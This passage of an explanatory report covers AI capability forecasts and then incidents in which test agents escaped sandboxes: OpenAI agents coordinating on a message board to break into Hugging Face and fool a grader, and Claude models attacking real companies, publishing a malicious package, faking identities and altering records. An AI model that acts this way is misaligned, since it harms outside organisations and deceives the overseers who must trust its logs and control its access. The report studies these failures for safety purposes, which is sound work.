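The February estimate did not depend on any single model, since leaving any one out gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The task times are less reliable, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. For comparison, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

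Other methods also find exponential growth. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, without timing anyone on new tasks, and found a doubling time of about six months. This support is only partly independent, because *BRIDGE* used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress. Three of them, including METR's horizon, sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, from a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate. Developers have not focused on those conditions in training.

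### Objections to the time horizon

Witkin makes the most thorough critique in *Against the METR graph*, and thinks the graph can't be fixed. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely have serious consequences for a single mistake. METR rated how messy its tasks were, and in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

Witkin also distrusts METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR had only about three successful timings per task, mostly from people in its staff's professional network, whom it paid by the hour with bonuses for speed. When METR compared such people with the engineers who maintained a piece of code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. A "five-hour" task might therefore take someone who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour.

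The usual reply is that an error of this kind does not change the growth rate. If every task time is ten times too long, correcting the error divides every horizon by ten and leaves the doubling time the same. With a doubling every 3.6 months, models would then reach any given horizon about a year later than estimated.

Witkin answers that the error probably grows with the length of the task, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. For example, METR's figures might show task length rising from 15 minutes to four hours, which is four doublings. If experts would need 10 minutes for the first task and 40 for the second, there were only two doublings, and the true doubling time is twice as long.

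*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested part of this by reanalysing the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether METR gave the harder tasks to better people, which could change the doubling time, so the reanalysis only partly answers Witkin's objection.

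METR has few long tasks, and these matter most for measuring the newest models. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. A trend through many models is steadier than any one measurement, so the wide range weakens claims about a particular model more than claims about the pace of progress.

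Models that cheat can also inflate the figures. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes many cases of cheating by GPT-5. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs. People then review these runs and correct the scores, but any cheating that goes undetected still counts as success.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. METR replies that the 80% horizon shows a very similar trend at shorter lengths, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. One broken task in 50 would cap the measured success rate at 98%. The success rate needed depends on the use. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs far more than 50%, but an attacker who can keep retrying an exploit may be satisfied with much less.

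### Real work inside AI companies

Two developers have published figures on how well their agents do their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

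In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's graph give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, it would mean a delay of a year and a half to two years. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October.

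Growth looks faster in OpenAI's figures for longer tasks. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. The 80% horizon could still grow slowly if agents often fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing background knowledge. Staff may also have given their agents different work as the models improved.

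METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Such ratings can show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

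### Forecasts that were too slow

Human forecasters can allow for things a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks by June 2022. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 13%, but the result was 50%, which they had not expected until around 2025. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, they expected 57%, but the result was 68%.

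The forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. They expected 70%, and the result was 67%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) notes that the forecasters had still expected faster progress than he had.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record on general questions. In 2025 the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group had given to progress as fast as actually occurred.

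| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious on all four questions, and the superforecasters were the more cautious of the two. But the questions are closely related, since one general advance in language models could decide all of them. The four misses are therefore weaker evidence of bias than four unrelated misses would be.

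The institute's 2025 study of biological risk found a similar error in forecasts of a dangerous capability. Most of the experts thought that no AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but further testing showed that one already had. A company that had relied on those forecasts to decide when to introduce its biology safeguards would have been at least five years late.

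Forecasts in large surveys of researchers have moved in the same direction. In 2022, the typical respondent to a survey by the research group AI Impacts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the following year's survey, that date was 13 years earlier, at 2047.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In early 2025 METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by almost 40%. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, though they believed afterwards that they had been faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that newer models speed programmers up, but METR can no longer say by how much, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

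The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates AI research and reaches superhuman ability by the end of 2027. It also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, by the middle of 2025. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted in August that the best model had reached about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario came out. That was about half the predicted gain. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it concluded that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

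Another commenter in the thread took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating trend, which predicted a horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. According to Naam, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the scenario was a few months early on that measure, and the commenter had given too much weight to one disappointing model.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, then sharply earlier in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, saying the intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building better AI) will come "in 2027 after all". In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow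 down. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, published days earlier after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the speed-up was probably mostly due to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

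Outsiders can't check this thoroughly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. When several forecasters change their predicted dates after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what the report contains.

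### Whether the misses share a cause

One explanation is anchoring, or starting from a familiar figure and adjusting it too little. This fits the MATH forecasts well. The forecasters knew that the best model scored 7%, so 13% may have seemed a bold prediction. In 2025, the seven-month doubling time was a similar anchor for anyone who gave the years before 2024 as much weight as the most recent year.

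Another explanation is that a new method changed the trend. The 50% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model that was trained further on scientific papers and web pages with mathematics, and that generated many answers to each problem and chose the most common one. Few forecasters in 2021 had reason to expect that combination. Epoch AI's results also support this explanation. On the three measures where progress sped up, separate trends for reasoning models and earlier models predicted later data best. Forecasters couldn't have fitted a trend for reasoning models before those models existed, but they could have allowed for some change of method by giving a wider range.

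Neither cause explains the errors in the other direction. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on tests with clear answers, such as mathematics, where developers can train a model on automatically checked attempts. They overestimated progress on resistance to misleading images and gains in programmers' productivity on large, familiar projects. *AI 2027* is an exception, because it overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which has automatic checks. It assumed that progress would accelerate, while most other forecasters assumed that it would not.

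This pattern is based on only a few cases, but it is a reason not to predict faster progress in every area just because forecasts underestimated progress in mathematics. Exploits are easy to check automatically, so a cautious developer should expect surprises in exploit writing before other dangerous capabilities.

### Reasons to expect slower change

Forecasters still disagree about how fast AI will advance, even when they accept the same measurements. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

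In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that AI research needs ideas, code and experiments, and that experiments require computing power, which AI researchers can't multiply by thinking faster. If a project spends half its time on programming and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast programming would only double the speed. Erdil also expects growth in computing power to slow as it becomes too expensive, and thinks that abilities such as carrying out long plans may take much longer to automate than mathematics and code.

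METR's study of Anthropic counts against the first of these arguments so far. METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. A limit on experiments might appear only after AI has taken over most of the other work. But AI could also reduce the number of experiments a project needs by choosing better ones, which would shrink the half spent waiting too.

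Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly than the technology. They also point to a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. METR's results on judgement are consistent with this.

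Their argument is more relevant to jobs and the economy than to the decision to release a model. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can try to break into its network with a new model on the day it comes out.

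## What a sandbox is, and the OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

Forecasts that are too low also cause problems inside the laboratory, because engineers design a test environment for the model they expect and may end up testing a stronger one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that carries out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. The model usually runs on separate machines, which hold its weights. An agent that escapes its sandbox can reach computers that the testers had closed off, but it has not copied itself anywhere.

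A sandbox limits which networks and machines the agent can reach. It separates runs so that one agent can't read or change another's work. It also keeps passwords, keys and other credentials out of the agent's reach, and keeps a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

A completely sealed computer would do all this, but few agents could work in one. A programming agent has to install software, and a research agent has to read web pages. Each needs an opening in the sandbox, and every such opening can go wrong in one of four ways.

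| Weakness | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broken boundary | The rule is right, but the software that enforces it has a flaw and the agent exploits it | Repair the flaw, and add a second barrier that does not depend on the first |
| Wrongly configured boundary | The software is sound, but someone has left a way through it open | Check the settings, and keep checking them |
| Access without stated limits | The tester opens a route on purpose but does not say what the agent may do with it | State the limits and enforce them |
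| Shared service | Each sandbox is sound, but several runs can write to the same place | Give each run its own copy, or stop runs from writing |

An agent with internet access for research, for instance, may not have been told whether it can create accounts or post messages, so there is no boundary for it to break.

### An escape on request

In April 2026 Anthropic described a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox. A simulated user had told the model to try to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox allowed connections to only a few chosen services, but the model broke through that limit, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites.

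The model was following an instruction when it escaped, so the escape shows that it could get out but not whether it would try to unprompted. The posting is evidence about what the model tends to do, though only from one run. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026), omits the instruction, which makes the escape sound like the model's own idea. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page names the case after the posting rather than the escape. Anthropic adds that the model did not show that it could reach its own weights or any of the company's internal systems.

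Less famous incidents are better evidence about unprompted escapes. Early versions of the model sometimes searched for credentials or tried to get around a sandbox while working on something else, and several times they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The company observed a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, nearly all with early versions. It attributes them to reckless attempts to finish a task and found no sign of a hidden goal. When it first let staff use these versions, it did not know how risky they were. Its automated tests are poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the problem appeared.

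### What OpenAI was testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes without being told to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

OpenAI turned off its safety classifiers so they would not block the test. It also ran the agents without its products' standing instructions to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. Its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these runs either. Leaving out the monitoring was harder to justify, because monitoring without blocking anything does not lower a score.

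According to OpenAI's August technical report, the main model was an internal research prototype, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. To find the limits of what these models could do, OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products allow.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. OpenAI ran Artifactory, JFrog's package service, on its own machines so that agents could install software without the sandboxes contacting public sites. But Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many runs used it with the same login, so it indirectly linked each sandbox to the internet and to the other sandboxes.

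### From a note in May to disclosure in July

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, and left a file there | |
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
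| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service | An alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which they advised did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents made the service fail | OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | |
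| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | OpenAI received an alert, traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and disclosed it |

The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not do. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried the package service because it was one of the few tools available. The 12 May note also concerned a file that an agent needed but could not get. The shared login already let agents write to the service, so they could leave such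 notes without breaking anything.

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had established that an ExploitGym run was using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. But the company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

OpenAI's July repair addressed the broken boundary but left many runs sharing one service. It blocked the flaws it knew about, removed the shared login from new runs and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. The rebuilt service could still fetch material from the internet. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight, by the report's clock.

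### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), follows the message board almost hour by hour. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

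By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but they were well organised. One agent with a large budget gave hundreds of assignments to others. Agents announced when they wanted the others to wait, and some signed their messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity.

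The agents exploited several kinds of weakness on the way. On 9 July, they took over a misconfigured sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the customer had let anyone on the internet run code inside it, and Modal's own platform was not compromised. Outsiders had also left the Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset. The agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

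Hugging Face reported in its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that there had been unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. The company recognised that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack, but did not know whose system it was. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' involvement until a week after the breach.

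The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none of them did. The agents did keep to some limits. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person.

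### Answers or the grader

The day after the disclosure, Willison (2026) described the incident as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report, released a month later, gives much the same explanation. It calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend.

OpenAI traced the habit to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. In rare cases, they also learned to leave messages for one another where OpenAI had given them no way to communicate.

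Tasks with no known solution then gave the agents a reason to use these habits. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's version of ExploitGym. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to find and use the board.

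Wijk and colleagues accept that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat, but they give a different motive for the attack. The agents already had the answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), they took four hours to develop a universal cheat for the test. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.

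The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, and an agent could want another's record either to copy a solution or to learn how the grader had treated it.

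OpenAI's shorter account supports the investigators on the main point, saying that most agents already had the right flag and kept going because of the grader. Both sides describe an attempt to pass a test by cheating, but they differ over what would have prevented it. If the agents had been looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet might have been enough, but agents that could already produce every flag would have carried on anyway.

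The check that the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the grader looked only at the flag, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting what they had. OpenAI would then have recorded successes on tasks that may have no solution.

Some earlier scores may have the same fault. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks, yet OpenAI's models had at some point produced a correct answer for all but 198. Either the estimate is too high for OpenAI's version of the test, or some models had found flags in a way the test was not meant to reward.

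### What the outside inquiry could establish

The investigators had six days at OpenAI over three visits, though the company had planned for two days. OpenAI set the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. They did not examine the message boards that agents had used in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's safeguards or its response. They also did not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

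OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without this being noted in the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

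They could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. The investigators report that each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

A short inquiry can miss much of the evidence. By the second visit, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators learned that agents had altered some of their own records only when they had this larger set.

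The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no lies but are not sure they would have noticed them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' goals.

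The two reports also seem to disagree about whether the sandboxes kept accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked a command's output. All the cases they found were small experiments meant for the automated grader. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The companies may keep several records of the same run, and the reports may refer to different ones. But investigators can't be certain that a record is complete if agents were able to alter it.

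### What pooled effort means for tests of single agents

Most of the capability tests described so far measure one agent at a time. Suppose that an attack has four steps, that an agent has a 5% chance of working out each one, and that a tester runs 100 agents. If the agents are isolated, each has to manage all four steps alone, and the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.05⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06%

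If they share every discovery, the group needs only one agent to solve each step:

(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)⁴ ≈ 98%

A tester who saw 100 isolated agents fail would have no reason to suspect this. The calculation overstates how well the group would do, because it assumes that the agents try each step independently and that every result reaches the others. In July, the real agents also duplicated work, ignored one another's requests to pause and broke their own runs.

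Sharing also weakens the limit on tokens. A limit of 10 million tokens per agent restricts an agent working alone, but 1,200 agents have 12 billion between them. An agent running low could pass its notes to another agent with the same task and more tokens left.

Some discoveries were possible only for a group. An agent can't see how the grader treats its answer, because its run ends when it submits. Several agents arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after they had stopped, at some risk to their own results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even in a very long run. They add that the group never found a general way past the check it expected, and that they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

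The sharing continued after a run ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. A tester who measured that model without first clearing the service would have credited it with the earlier agents' work.

Results on propensity also change when agents act in a group. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, some only briefly. A test of a single agent could have counted the initial hesitation as good behaviour.

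After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the infrastructure around an ExploitGym task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than the July tests might imply, but the reduction would also have to hold when agents can read one another's messages.

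Agents that read the same board are not independent trials either, so the rule of three does not apply to them. If one discovery or persuasive message can change what all of them do, a tester may learn little more from 1,200 runs than from one.

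## Tests that were connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to break through a boundary to reach Hugging Face. Within two weeks of that disclosure, reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI described tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations without breaking any boundary, because they already had internet access. In tests built by Irregular, the connection was a mistake. AISI had connected its agents on purpose but had not told them what they could use the connection for.

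### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, all capture-the-flag tasks with fictional targets, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. The earliest of these runs dated from April, but neither company noticed until the review in late July.

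The six runs made up three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a group of internet-connected runs that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What led it away from its target | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Broke into the real company's systems and, in the worst run, deleted a user's account | The model lost access |
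| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the test mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | PyPI removed the package within an hour, after 15 outside systems had run it |
| An internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
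| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable | Broke into an outsider's machine and read personal information | The model ran out of tokens |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other work, and found no other case as serious. The figures do not measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because the search covered every run that might have had an internet connection, and many may not have had one.

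OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes a similar accident at Irregular. A fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and the test was again connected to the internet by mistake. The model used a basic security flaw to break into the real site. Irregular told OpenAI that other developers had had related incidents in the same testing environment, so a fault at one contractor can affect several companies' tests.

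### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had a false description of their surroundings and had been told to attack as part of a hacking exercise. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

In September it withdrew much of this. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it now also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

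Much of the evidence came from rerunning parts of the incidents. The researchers restarted a model at a chosen point in the record, changed one detail, and counted how often it took the harmful action again. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, so nothing reached the internet.

The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. In about 11% of unaltered reruns, it wrote that its target might be real. Adding signs of a real internet raised this to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, as before. Adding a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the route it had planned, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

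Mythos 5 was able to recognise the evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each output from the incident by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1%. Part of this difference may be because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while nobody had asked the model during its task.

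Reminding Mythos 5 of its task's limits worked only briefly. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the latest message told it to deal only with systems named in its task, in 55% when it had taken one turn since that reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. It never stopped in reruns without a reminder.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model engaged with the company in about two-thirds of reruns, with or without further signs that the company was real. When the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was limited to reading. An explicit ban in the instructions reduced the rate to zero. For this model, a clear statement of scope might have prevented the incident.

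The reruns also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. The research model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns that started from the point where it had recognised a real company. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about half of all runs would still be going after 120 actions (0.945¹² ≈ 0.51). Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, some runs might never stop.

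All these reruns begin with a record of a model misbehaving, which may make it more likely to continue. They are better at showing which changes matter than at estimating how often a model would start such an attack.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training of Mythos 5, but it now considers leaving out one kind of task a mistake. These tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without, and it released the second, which its staff found more usable.

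### A simulated repeat with newer models

Anthropic tested whole runs with simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

The newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but no better than some of their predecessors. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted harmfully in 21% and 22% of runs. Weaker models may have been less able to carry out an attack, so the comparison doesn't show that the older models were more careful.

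Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. The AI agent that ran the simulation was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often models face an impossible task with unclear permissions in real work. In every harmful run, the model had also said, correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

In a second experiment, models worked on ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 56%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Here the newer models did improve on the older ones. The result also suggests that the problem with Mythos 5 is not limited to hacking.

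### Internet access without stated limits

AISI's July test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

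In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

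According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol also used a credential that another company's model had left in public view. Without these leftovers, fewer runs might have gone out of scope.

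### The October investigations

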